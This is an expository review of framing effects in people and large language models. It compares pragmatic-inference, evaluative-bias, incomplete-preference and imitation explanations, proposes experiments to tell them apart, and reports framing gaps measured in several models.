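# Experiments that separate pragmatic inference from bias in language models' framing effects

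## Framing effects and the rival explanations for them

A framing effect is a systematic difference in choice or judgment between two wordings, called frames, that ostensibly describe the same fact or outcome. Psychologists have documented such effects in people for more than four decades, and researchers now look for them in large language models. Researchers disagree about what these effects reveal. A chooser who switches options when the wording changes may be incoherent, or may have drawn a sensible conclusion from the speaker's choice of words. A model might also switch because it learned from text written by people, who switch too.

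The standard example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to choose between two programs for responding to a disease outbreak that threatened to kill 600 people. One group read about the programs in terms of lives saved, and the other in terms of deaths.

| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option |
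|---|---|---|---|
| Gains (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Losses (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

The framing gap, which is the rate of a choice under one frame minus its rate under the other, was 50 percentage points, even though both frames describe the same outcomes. If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die, and the two gambles are equivalent in the same way. Each gamble has the same average outcome as the sure option beside it, since a third of 600 is 200, so preferring the sure option is risk aversion and preferring the gamble is risk seeking. The students were mostly risk averse about saving lives and mostly risk seeking about losing them. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in university faculty and physicians.

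Researchers call this design risky-choice framing. Attribute framing is simpler because it describes a single property of one object in either positive or negative terms. The usual example is ground beef, which people rate higher when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". Sher and McKenzie, in the encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, list this example alongside a finding that people give a research team more money when they read about its successes than about its failures. Some of the explanations below fit the beef example much better than the disease problem.

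### Why the result looked irrational

Description invariance is the principle that preferences should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions a person reads. Five years after the disease problem appeared, Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, ranked it among the principles behind expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Many theorists had already given up one of these principles, cancellation, which says that a choice should ignore any circumstance in which the options have the same outcome. Transitivity, which says that whoever prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, was open to question. Dominance and invariance looked essential. Dominance requires choosing an option that is better in one circumstance and at least as good in all the others, and invariance seemed too obvious to need stating.

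The disease problem mattered because of that ranking. Theorists had relaxed the theory of rational choice to allow violations of the weaker principles, but nobody wanted to relax invariance, which people violate in the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that no single theory could both describe how people choose and prescribe how they should.

They counted two descriptions as the same problem if the chooser would see them that way on reflection, because they did not want to decide for the chooser which descriptions are equivalent. They reported that their respondents were puzzled by their own conflicting answers and wished to be consistent. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, point out that this evidence was anecdotal. They cite Frisch's 1993 count of people who had answered the two versions of the disease problem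 differently. In one experiment, 69% of them agreed afterwards that the versions should be treated the same, but in another only 47% did.

Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, objects to the reflection test itself. Comparing two versions side by side is a different task from reading one version and choosing, and people may interpret the same words differently in the two tasks. If they do, their judgment on reflection has no special authority over their original choice. Fisher calls this proposal speculative. It is also hard to check by interviewing readers because, under the proposal, they may not notice that their interpretation has changed.

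### What a choice of words gives away

Sher and McKenzie (2006) gave a more damaging reply in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*. They argue that a framing effect is evidence of irrationality only if the frames are information equivalent as well as logically equivalent. Two frames are logically equivalent if each implies the other. They are information equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice of one over the other.

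Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that two logically equivalent frames, A and B, can tell a listener different things, even though whatever follows from one also follows from the other. A listener never learns A by itself, only that a speaker said "A", and that fact is not logically equivalent to the speaker's having said "B". This applies to experiments too, because experimenters have to choose words to convey a proposition.

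The formal version is short. Let C be some background condition that matters to the choice, and suppose speakers use wording "A" more often when C holds than when it doesn't:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

If "A" and "B" are the only wordings available, Bayes' rule then gives

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

so a listener who hears "A" should think C more likely than a listener who hears "B".

In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. The die had either one black side and five white ones, or five black sides and one white. When the rolls came up three black and three white, 83% of the people whose die had one black side reported the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People were more likely to mention black when it came up more often than the die would lead them to expect. If a listener who has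 no idea which die was used hears that it "came up black three out of six times", they should put the chance that it had one black side at about 70%, or 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36). After a report of three whites, the chance is about 21%.

A reference point is the level against which a speaker or listener judges a quantity high or low. Someone who writes "25% fat" on a package probably thinks that is a lot of fat for ground beef, so a shopper who doesn't know what is normal and rates the beef lower has learned something from the label. A speaker's wording also conveys their attitude. When Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe a research team, participants gave the success rate more often for a brilliant team than for a hopeless one with the same record.

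### Reading the number and reading the speaker

In pragmatic inference, a listener draws conclusions from a speaker's choice of words that go beyond the words' literal meaning. This can occur in a framing problem in two different ways.

People may read the numbers as lower bounds, so that "200 people will be saved" means at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" means at least 400 will. The two sure options then differ, because 200 survivors is the worst case under the gain wording and the best case under the loss wording. It would be sensible to take the sure option under the first wording and refuse it under the second. Fisher credits Mandel (2014) with evidence that links this reading to framing effects in people. Some experimenters have added the word "exactly" to remove the difference. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that the lower-bound reading explains much, because similar effects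 occur in gambles for money, where it is hard to believe that anyone reads a sure sum as a minimum.

Readers can also draw pragmatic inferences from the choice of frame, however they interpret the number. A shopper who is certain that exactly 25% of the beef is fat can still wonder why the label mentions fat rather than lean meat.

Studies of people give good evidence that listeners can draw this second kind of inference from attribute frames and that they do so, but the evidence for the disease problem is much thinner. Sher and McKenzie showed people a full description of both programs, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programs to a committee. Among those who preferred the sure option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. The wording of the sure option therefore does indicate the speaker's preference. But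 these speakers tended to describe the gamble in mixed terms, with some people saved and some dead, whereas the classic problem describes both options as gains or both as losses. In a separate experiment, people asked to persuade a listener to choose the sure option did tend to use "saved" for both programs, though Sher and McKenzie thought the set-up might be too artificial to trust. As of 2025, McKenzie and colleagues knew of no work establishing that a gain wording for both options gives a listener reason to favor the sure one, which leaves a significant gap in the information account of the most famous framing effect.

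### Implicature and leakage

Philosophers of language have a narrower notion than pragmatic inference called implicature, which is something a speaker intends to convey without literally saying it. Fisher (2020), in *Framing Effects and Context in Language Comprehension*, uses an example from Paul Grice. Someone is asked how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and replies that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener assumes the remark about prison is relevant and infers that the speaker thinks the friend may be dishonest. The speaker can cancel the suggestion, for example by adding that somebody framed the last three people in that job for fraud.

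Information leakage is what a speaker's choice of frame reveals, whether or not the speaker intends it, and it requires only a regularity in how people talk. Sher and McKenzie gave participants one full cup of water and one empty cup and asked them, "just to get things started", to pour water from one to the other and set down either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". When asked for a half-empty cup, 69% set down the one that had started full, compared with 46% when asked for a half-full cup. Either cup would have satisfied the request. Participants were responding to a regularity in speech that nobody had pointed out to them, and in follow-up versions with other fractions, they could not guess what the pouring was for.

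The two notions can differ within a single sentence. A person who says "Girls are just as good as boys at math" probably means to affirm equality, but the sentence makes boys the standard. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, tested how well people notice this structure. Those who scored higher were more likely, after reading a report containing such sentences, to judge the group used as the standard naturally better at math. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if the framing effect depends on inference.

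Where to draw the line between implicature and leakage remains open. Fisher argues that reference-point information can count as implicature, given an extra maxim of Grice's that speakers should choose wording that makes the appropriate reply easy. Sher and McKenzie take no position. In practice, an experimenter has to remove the two in different ways. The speaker can disown an implicature, but leakage stops only if the listener believes that the speaker's opinions did not affect the wording, for instance because a coin toss decided it.

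### Explanations that need no information

Suppose the wording carries no information, or the chooser ignores whatever it carries. A framing effect could appear all the same.

Evaluative bias is a response to the positive or negative wording itself that persists even when the wording is uninformative. For attribute framing, Levin and colleagues proposed that "lean" calls up good associations and "fat" bad ones, and that these associations influence how people judge the beef. Fisher objects that frames without a good or bad side also produce effects. People who hear that a glass is "half empty" are more likely to conclude that it used to be full, which feelings about emptiness can't explain. This objection shows that associations can't explain all framing effects, though they may still contribute to the one found with beef.

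Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, is the best-known account of the disease problem. In this theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a neutral reference point, and each further life or dollar gained or lost counts for less than the one before. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size. People also overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. The "saved" wording sets the reference point at 600 dead. Saving 200 people is then worth well over a third of saving 600, so people prefer the sure option. The "die" wording sets the reference point at nobody dead, which makes 400 deaths more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so people prefer the gamble. For example, on a square-root curve that leaves out the probability weights and the extra weight of losses, the sure gain scores 14.1 and the gamble 8.2, while the sure loss scores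 −20 and the gamble −16.3.

Fuzzy-trace theory, from the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, explains the effect without the curve. The theory holds that people store both the exact numbers in a problem and its gist, and that adults mostly choose by the gist. The gist of the gain version is "some people live" against "maybe some live, maybe nobody does", and the sure option looks better because some survivors are better than none. The gist of the loss version is "some people die" against "maybe nobody dies, maybe some do", which favors the gamble. On this account, the "nobody" branch of the gamble produces most of the effect, so deleting it from the text should shrink the effect. Whether people read 200 as a minimum should matter little. Fisher cites 2016 work by Chick, Reyna and Corbin in which lower-bound readings failed to explain the whole effect.

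The imitation hypothesis, which is specific to language models, is that a model shows a framing effect because it reproduces human responses from its training text. That text often includes the disease problem and people's usual answers to it. The model might be repeating this one famous result, or it might have learned a general human habit. Testing it on unfamiliar problems helps to distinguish these possibilities. The instructions also matter, because a model asked to predict how people will answer should show a framing gap if people do, and its answer doesn't indicate what it would choose itself.

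Imitation is hard to separate from leakage as an explanation, because the text a model imitates also records how people choose frames. A model could learn from that text that "25% fat" tends to describe fattier beef, and then rate the beef lower for the same reason a sensible shopper would.

### Preferences that a frame can tip

A frame can also change a choice without conveying information. Expected utility theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that given any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Adding a dollar to either option would break exact indifference, but a person with incomplete preferences may still have no preference after the dollar is added. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of someone who values a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no precise figure. That person may have no preference between the hat and $14, or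 between the hat and $15, even though $15 is better than $14.

The same goes for trade-offs. If someone gives the first of two attributes between two and three times the weight of the second, scores of 5 and 5 beat scores of 4 and 6 at any weight in that range. But there is no answer to whether 5 and 5 beats 4 and 7.5, because 4 and 7.5 is ahead at a weight of two and behind at a weight of three, and the person's values don't determine which weight is right.

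In the disease problem, a person may care about both guaranteeing that some people survive and preserving a chance that everyone does, with no settled rule for trading one against the other. "Saved" may bring the guarantee to mind, and "die" the chance. The frame then tips the choice, though neither option is worse by the person's own values. This can look identical to evaluative bias in choice data, because both effects would persist even if the person were assured that the wording conveys no information. Evaluative bias differs in that it can push people toward an option they have reason to rank lower.

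### Whether a framing effect is an error

McKenzie and colleagues (2025) build on these ideas using a distinction Funder drew in 1987 between errors, which violate a norm on materials an experimenter has constructed, and mistakes, which are consequential bad choices under natural conditions. People make errors with visual illusions, for example, because they judge a drawing using cues that work well in a world with depth. Defenders of human rationality often concede that people make errors but deny that these are mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues deny that typical framing effects are either. They argue that invariance, or choosing the same way under each frame, is required only if preferences are complete and the frames convey the same choice-relevant information. Attribute frames often convey different information, so ignoring the frame could itself be a mistake. For risky choices, their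 argument relies on preferences being incomplete.

They also tested people's own judgments in experiments not yet published. In one, participants read that a doctor could describe a treatment as curing 80% of patients or as leaving 20% sick, and saw the results in a pie chart. Just over half thought it would be in the patient's interest to let the doctor's wording influence her. In another, people answered both versions of a slightly modified disease problem, and 71% chose the sure option when the outcomes were framed as gains, compared with 55% when they were framed as losses. Those who had switched rated switching as more reasonable than the others did (1.3 against 0.1, on a scale from −3 to 3), and arguments for and against invariance barely changed anyone's view. The ratings can't settle what is rational, because people who have just been inconsistent have a motive to call it reasonable,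 and the disease results cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question. But the ratings do count against the old claim that people who show framing effects wish they didn't.

Some effects still look like errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most common pair, chosen by 73%, was the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, chosen by 3%, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so each outcome is $10 better at the same odds. When another 86 people saw the two pairs with the amounts already combined, all of them chose the better one. A version of the original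 problem with real payoffs produced a similar pattern.

Neither defense works here, because dominance doesn't require complete preferences or information equivalence. McKenzie and colleagues accept this, but reply that such traps may have no counterpart outside the laboratory, and that people are often protected because they stay consistent with an arbitrary first choice. They may well be right about mistakes outside the laboratory, but the laboratory choice is still an error. The error is narrower than it first appears, because the loss comes from combining two choices, and a person who answers one version of the disease problem makes only one.

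Fisher gives an example of a genuine violation. A customer tries on a yellow dress without knowing that Givenchy made it, then rates its fit higher if the shop assistant calls it "the Givenchy one" than if the assistant calls it "the yellow one". She has already felt how the dress fits, and the name adds nothing about that, so Fisher attributes the difference to snobbery. The equivalent in the disease problem would be a reader who takes the numbers as exact and knows that the speaker's views did not influence the wording. If that reader has a settled preference between the programs and still switches programs when the wording changes, the switch would be hard to excuse.

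## What each explanation predicts

A framing gap on the plain disease problem fits every explanation above, so finding one in a language model does little to show what causes it. The explanations make different predictions about when the gap should shrink. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, reason the same way about cases where weak evidence for a conclusion lowers people's belief in it. For example, a juror who hears a prosecutor call a single witness with circumstantial evidence may conclude that the defendant is innocent. Social and non-social explanations can both account for this, so Barnett and colleagues study when it happens. Doing the same for framing requires a more exact account of what a listener infers.

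### A listener who reasons about the speaker

Let "state" stand for whatever the listener wants to know, such as whether an item is better or worse than usual, and "frame" for the speaker's wording. Bayes' rule then gives

P(state | frame) ∝ P(frame | state) × P(state)

P(state) is how likely the listener thought the state was before hearing the frame. P(frame | state) is how often the listener thinks a speaker would use this frame in that state. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The listener multiplies the two numbers for each possible state, then scales the results so they add up to one.

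A cooperative speaker might use the positive frame 80% of the time when an item is better than usual and 30% of the time when it is worse. Suppose the listener starts with even odds. After a positive frame, multiplying each rate by the starting probability gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for "better" and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for "worse", so belief in "better" rises to 0.40 / 0.55, or 73%. After a negative frame, the products are 0.10 and 0.35, so the belief falls to 0.10 / 0.45, or 22%. The speaker's rates are invented, but they are close to the 83% and 36% that Sher and McKenzie observed when people described rolls of a die.

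If a coin toss decides the wording, the positive frame appears half the time in either state, so either frame leaves the listener's belief at 50%. If the coin decides on only half of all occasions and the speaker decides on the rest, the positive frame's rates in the two states move halfway toward 50%, to 65% and 40%. The positive frame then raises belief to 62%, and the negative frame lowers it to 37%. A listener who thinks there is a 50% chance that a coin chose the wording should reach the same figures. A reader who only partly believes an experimenter's claim that the wording is random should therefore still respond to the frame, but less than if the speaker always chose it.

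The pragmatic explanation depends on what the listener believes about the speaker. Experimenters usually assign frames at random, as McKenzie and colleagues note, so the wording carries no actual information. Participants who don't know this may read the problem as they would any other message, and telling them about the random assignment changes only what they believe.

One frame can be more informative than the other. In the example, the positive frame multiplies the odds of "better" by 2.7, while the negative frame divides them by 3.5. McKenzie and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in people, who were more likely to infer that a "half empty" glass had been full than that a "half full" glass had been empty. Speakers usually describe containers by how full they are, so "empty" is the stronger signal.

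Pragmatic inference also predicts a smaller framing effect when the listener has strong prior knowledge. A listener who is already 95% sure that the item is better ends up at 98% after the positive frame and 84% after the negative one, a difference of only 14 points. McKenzie and colleagues report a similar pattern in people, from a 2017 experiment by Leong and others. Participants who knew a lot about basketball were much less affected by whether a player "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots, but were as affected as anyone else by the framing of a medical treatment. This result favors pragmatic inference but doesn't rule out evaluative bias, because expertise could also make people rely less on the associations of words.

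Barnett and colleagues apply Bayes' rule within the Rational Speech Act framework, a family of formal models in which speakers and listeners reason about each other. In the basic version, the listener imagines a speaker who tends to choose the statement that would bring a literal listener, who takes words at face value, closest to the truth. This version cannot produce the 80% and 30% above, because a literal listener learns the same thing from two logically equivalent frames, so the imagined speaker has no reason to prefer either. For framing, the rates have to come from observing how people talk.

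### Speakers with an agenda

Barnett and colleagues extend the framework to a speaker who wants to be truthful but also wants the listener to reach a particular conclusion. The parameter β sets the weight of the second aim, and when it is zero the speaker only tries to inform. A listener who suspects a high β discounts evidence for the speaker's preferred conclusion, and may even treat a weak argument as evidence against it, because a motivated speaker would have used a stronger argument if they had one.

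In a test of this on people, 723 participants judged whether five hidden sticks averaged more or less than five inches. Two contestants, who stood to gain from opposite verdicts, each revealed one stick, and the main analysis covers judgments made after the first. Participants had said beforehand which sticks they expected a contestant to show. Among the 67% who expected the strongest evidence first, a stick only an inch from five inches in the first contestant's favor lowered average belief in that contestant's case to 35, on a scale where 50 was neutral. Among the others, it stayed at 50. The researchers measured these expectations rather than assigning them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they thought about the game.

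The broader evidence for this kind of listener is mixed. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of how language models handle persuasion, cites research suggesting that a Bayesian model in the Rational Speech Act tradition best captures how people weigh advice from someone with a motive. It also cites work in which people failed to guard against speakers who exploit their pragmatic reasoning, which a speaker could do with a frame.

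A seller and an opponent should use frames differently. A seller wants the buyer to like the item whatever its quality, and so uses the positive frame almost every time. If the seller uses it for 95% of better items and 90% of worse ones, the buyer learns almost nothing from it, but a negative frame still lowers the buyer's belief that the item is better to 33%. An opponent wins only if the listener guesses wrong. If the opponent simply swapped the frames, the listener would soon notice and read every frame backwards. In the solution Leong (2020) gives in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, the speaker should choose frames at random and the listener should ignore them. Leong tested this prediction on people with a game about cups of water.

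| Who or what chooses the frame | Positive frame used if better / if worse | Belief in "better" after positive frame | Belief in "better" after negative frame | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative speaker | 80% / 30% | 73% | 22% | 51 points |
| Cooperative speaker half the time, coin half the time | 65% / 40% | 62% | 37% | 25 points |
| Coin, or an opponent playing well | 50% / 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
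| Seller | 95% / 90% | 51% | 33% | 18 points |
| Opponent who swaps the frames and whom the listener sees through | 30% / 80% | 27% | 78% | −51 points |

### How much of the gap goes away

For risky choices, the framing gap, G, is the percentage who choose the sure option under the gain wording minus the percentage who choose it under the loss wording. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) uses this measure for language models. For attribute frames, G can be the percentage who accept the item under the positive wording minus the percentage under the negative wording.

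The experiments that matter most here compare two gaps:

D = G in the ordinary condition − G in the manipulated condition

Suppose buyers accept an item with a probability equal to their belief that it is better than usual. With a cooperative speaker, G is 51 points. If the buyers then learn that the wording was chosen by a coin flip, and believe it, G falls to zero and D is 51. If an evaluative bias adds 10 points regardless of how the wording was chosen, G becomes 61 with the cooperative speaker and 10 with the coin flip, while D is still 51. Information can't explain the 10 points that remain. Real choices may not separate this way, because the two influences need not be additive.

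Researchers have to estimate D directly, because the gap may be the same size in both conditions even when its estimate is clearly above zero in one and too uncertain to distinguish from zero in the other.

Even a large D can be misleading. Chandramouli and Gernand asked six language models to choose for themselves in four scenarios, and in some conditions let them read a few cards about the options first. With no cards, GPT-4.1 took the sure option 100% of the time under gain wording and 38% of the time under loss wording. With four cards, the figures were 100% and 96%, so G fell from 62 points to 4. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, and the gain figure was already at its maximum, so a general push toward the sure option would have narrowed the gap even if the model was still as sensitive to wording. Reading more may also have reduced that sensitivity, but the drop in G could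 have occurred without it. The prompt format also differed between the conditions with and without cards.

This ceiling problem can be large. Suppose 90% choose the sure option under one wording and 40% under the other, a gap of 50 points. If new information multiplies the odds of choosing it by nine under both wordings, the rates become 99% and 86%, and the gap shrinks to 13 points. The switch from loss to gain wording multiplies the odds by 13.5 both before and after, yet D is 37 points. Experimenters can guard against this by using problems where neither rate starts near 0% or 100%, and by reporting all four rates. They also need a control text of similar length. For example, if one group reads that a coin toss chose the wording, another could read that a coin toss chose the color of the page.

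### What each manipulation blocks

A reader can draw pragmatic inferences from the number or from the speaker's choice of frame, and the two most direct manipulations each block only one of these routes. Writing "exactly 200 people will be saved" blocks the lower-bound reading ("at least 200"), but the reader can still infer something from the speaker's decision to mention survivors. Telling the reader that a coin toss chose the wording blocks that inference but leaves "200" open to a lower-bound reading. If the whole gap between frames came from lower-bound readings, the coin toss would not reduce it, and an experimenter who tried nothing else might wrongly conclude that pragmatic inference played no part. An experimenter who only added "exactly" could likewise miss an effect that came entirely from the speaker's choice of frame. One null result therefore can't refute the pragmatic account.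 To test the whole account, an experiment has to block both routes at once and check that readers understood and believed what they read.

Other changes affect more than the experimenter intends. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* notes that the sure option in the classic problem leaves 400 people unmentioned, while the gamble states both of its outcomes. Completing the sure option, as in "200 people saved and 400 people not saved", greatly changes the effect in people. The longer version rules out the lower-bound reading, but it also brings losses into the gain wording, so evaluative bias would predict a smaller gap as well. Adding "exactly" is a cleaner test because it doesn't introduce losses. An opposed speaker may make readers distrust the numbers, and that distrust alone could shrink the gap. The experimenter can reduce this risk by guaranteeing that both wordings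 are true.

Experimenters can also limit the speaker's choice without making it random. Leong asked people to imagine a friend reading from a torn label on a package of beef. If only the fat figure is legible and the friend says "15% fat", the listener learns little from the wording, because the friend had hardly any choice. If only the lean figure is legible and the friend still says "15% fat", the listener learns more than usual. Pragmatic inference predicts a smaller gap in the first case and a larger one in the second, but evaluative bias predicts the same gap in both. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) used the same reasoning in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, which reports six experiments on people. Some restricted the speaker's choice, and others set speaker against listener. The researchers expected the framing effect to shrink wherever the frame gave no useful or trustworthy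 cue.

Leong argues that a null result may not refute the leakage account, even when the manipulation targets the right route. Sher and McKenzie earlier compared frames to facial expressions. In their example, Bob may know that a nervous disorder turns up the corners of Sue's mouth and still get the impression that she is happy. If inferences from frames are similarly fast and mostly unconscious, a reader could know that a coin flip determined the wording and still draw the usual inference.

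This defense preserves the claim that inference causes the framing effect, but gives up the claim that the effect is reasonable under those conditions, because a listener who believes in the coin toss should stay at 50%. It also makes the account hard to test from choices alone, since an inference that persists whatever the reader knows about the speaker produces the same choices as evaluative bias. Measuring beliefs would help, because a reader who can't suppress the inference should still report that "25% fat" beef is fattier than most, while a reader with only an evaluative bias should judge its fat content the same under either label but like it less when it is labeled "25% fat."

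People can withhold at least some inferences of this kind. Someone who hears "the tall glass" normally expects a shorter glass nearby, because otherwise the speaker would have little reason to say "tall". *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment in which listeners drew such inferences from an ordinary speaker but not from one introduced as having an impairment that affected language. The second speaker also mislabeled objects and kept giving redundant descriptions, so listeners could learn from experience that the extra words meant little. A reader who is simply told about a coin toss has to trust the experimenter.

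### The predictions side by side

The table gives each explanation's prediction for the framing gap when a person or a language model chooses for itself. The fourth row also covers beliefs.

| Change to the experiment | Pragmatic inference | Evaluative bias | Incomplete preferences | Imitation (models only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add "exactly" to the quantities | Shrinks if it came from lower-bound readings, otherwise stays | Stays | Stays | Follows the human pattern in the training text |
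| Say that a coin toss chose the wording | Shrinks if it came from the speaker's choice, otherwise stays | Stays | Stays | Follows the human pattern, or stays if the model repeats a familiar answer |
| Make the speaker an opponent, with both wordings true | Shrinks if it came from the speaker's choice, otherwise stays | Stays | Stays | As for the coin toss |
| Ask what the reader infers | Beliefs differ by frame and account for the choices | Beliefs agree, choices differ | Beliefs agree, choices differ | Both resemble people's answers |
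| Make one option clearly better by the chooser's own values | Shrinks, unless the inference is strong enough to outweigh the advantage | Can persist | Disappears | Follows the human pattern |
| Use an unfamiliar problem | Persists if the wording is informative there | Persists | Persists if the chooser has no settled trade-off there | Disappears if the model was repeating a known problem, persists if it learned a general habit |

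An experimenter could separate evaluative bias from incomplete preferences by raising the number of people the sure option saves until the chooser firmly prefers that option under neutral wording. If loss wording still makes the chooser gamble, incomplete preferences are no longer a good explanation.

Asking the same chooser both versions gives a weaker test. *Choices without preferences*, a 2025 paper in *Psychological Review*, argues that people with incomplete preferences can sensibly be "coherently arbitrary", making an arbitrary first choice and sticking to it in related problems. The gap should then be large between people who each see one version and smaller when one person answers both. For a language model, the gap would be large between separate conversations and small within one. But a biased chooser who wants to appear consistent would produce the same pattern.

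Imitation makes no fixed prediction, because it depends on what people do and how much of that appears in the training text. Versions of the disease problem with a coin toss are rare in that text, so a model that had only learned the usual answers might keep giving them after reading about the coin toss, which would look like evaluative bias. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge that they couldn't check whether their scenarios were in any model's training data.

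The evidence for imitation would be stronger if models showed a human quirk that the other explanations don't predict. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compares risky choices by reasoning models and conversational ones, reports a possible example. Two conversational models from the Qwen family chose almost at random between losses but far more consistently between gains, similar to a pattern in the paper's human data. However, losses may simply be harder to compare for both models and people, which would explain the pattern without imitation.

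### How far attenuation counts as evidence

A large D in a well-controlled experiment shows that the chooser responds to how informative the frame is. Evaluative bias alone can't produce that result, though the choices may still be incoherent.

The chooser may overreact in the ordinary condition. In the example, the cooperative speaker's choice of frame justifies a 51-point shift in belief. A listener who shifts by 80 points, and not at all when a coin toss picks the frame, has a larger D than the ideal listener but follows Bayes' rule less closely. Detecting this overreaction requires knowing how often speakers use each frame, and researchers don't yet have good figures for the joint gain and loss wordings of the disease problem.

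The chooser may also adjust too little. If 25 points of the gap remain after the coin-toss statement, the listener in the example has responded correctly if they think the statement is as likely to be true as false, but has made an error if they fully believe it. The experimenter therefore has to ask the chooser how likely the statement is to be true.

The average gap can also be zero even when the wording changes many choices. If 20% of people would take the sure option only under the gain wording and another 20% only under the loss wording, the two groups cancel out. A language model's gaps can cancel out across scenarios in the same way, with 30 points in one and −30 in another. Researchers can check for this by running each version of each scenario many times in fresh conversations and reporting each scenario's gap separately.

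Finally, a language model may show attenuation because it imitates people. Its training text contains many examples of people dismissing a sales pitch or a random message, and the model could reproduce that habit along with the framing effect itself. Attenuation in a model is therefore evidence against a fixed response to positive and negative words, but not against imitation.

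## How strongly current models respond to gain and loss wording

Some language models have framing gaps larger than the 50-point gap Tversky and Kahneman found in students. Chandramouli and Gernand measured the gap in six models that answer without first working through the problem in writing. Their four scenarios resemble the disease problem: an outbreak threatens 600 people, a storm threatens 600 pieces of city equipment, a wildfire threatens 600 hectares of forest, and an organization may lose a $600,000 reserve fund. The sure option saves a third of what is at risk, and the gamble saves all of it or none. Each scenario had a gain version and a loss version. The models chose for themselves, in a new conversation each time, and answered with a single letter.

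In some conditions, the models could open information cards about the options before choosing. The table gives the percentage of runs without cards in which each model chose the sure option, then the framing gap in percentage points at each card limit, calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model | Sure option, gain / loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
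| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Without cards, all six gaps were in the direction usually seen in people, as was the effect that earlier researchers found in GPT-3. A group of 198 students also responded to the scenarios, and their gap was 19 points when they had opened at most one card. That figure isn't comparable with the models' gaps, because the students saw each topic in only one wording and always saw the gain scenarios first.

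### What the information cards changed

Each scenario had seven cards, and each card gave one line about each option on a subject such as cost, timing or the worst case. A model could open up to two, three or four cards. Chandramouli and Gernand chose 10 points as the threshold below which a gap would matter little in practice. They counted a gap as within the threshold only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay between −10 and 10. They called a model "swayed" if the gap was at least 10 points and the interval excluded zero, and treated everything else as inconclusive.

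Only 2 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit fell within the threshold. Ten were still swayed by the wording, and six were inconclusive. GPT-4.1 narrowly qualified with four cards, with an interval that reached 9.4 points. Qwen3 qualified with two cards, but its gap rose back to 10 points with four. GPT-4o-mini's gap grew by 30 points between two cards and four.

The smaller gaps do not clearly support pragmatic inference. A clean test of that account would change what the reader believes about the speaker while keeping the options the same. The cards contained nothing about who wrote the scenario or why, and most of them made the gamble less attractive. In the outbreak scenario, for example, the gamble takes effect about two weeks late and has unknown side effects. Only the card on benefits gave the gamble an advantage, but the models most often opened the cards on reliability and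 the worst case.

When the cards favor the sure option, a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model is less sensitive to the wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap fell from 27 points to 7, but its sensitivity stayed about the same in a regression covering all versions of the scenarios. Loss wording divided the odds of choosing the sure option by about eight both with no cards and with four.

The cards also exposed models to both frames, because the benefits card described what each option would save and the worst-case card described what it would lose. In the outbreak scenario, the worst-case card added that 400 people are not saved. Like the completed sure option in studies of people, this addition rules out the lower-bound reading but also brings a loss into the gain version, so it can't separate pragmatic inference from evaluative bias. With a limit of four cards, GPT-4o-mini opened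 both the benefits and worst-case cards in at least 81% of runs but still had a gap of 66 points.

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak scenario when the sure option read "400 people will die for certain". Without that scenario, their gaps were between 0 and 3 points at every card limit above zero. The models may have recognized the textbook problem or responded to the mention of deaths, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

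### Reasoning models and conversational models

Chandramouli and Gernand did not test reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They cite *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, published in February 2026, as evidence that such models are largely insensitive to gain and loss framing. That study tested 20 models, including six intermediate training checkpoints, and 360 people on the same three pairs of gambles. One pair offers a choice between an 80% chance of 5,000 and a guaranteed 3,500.

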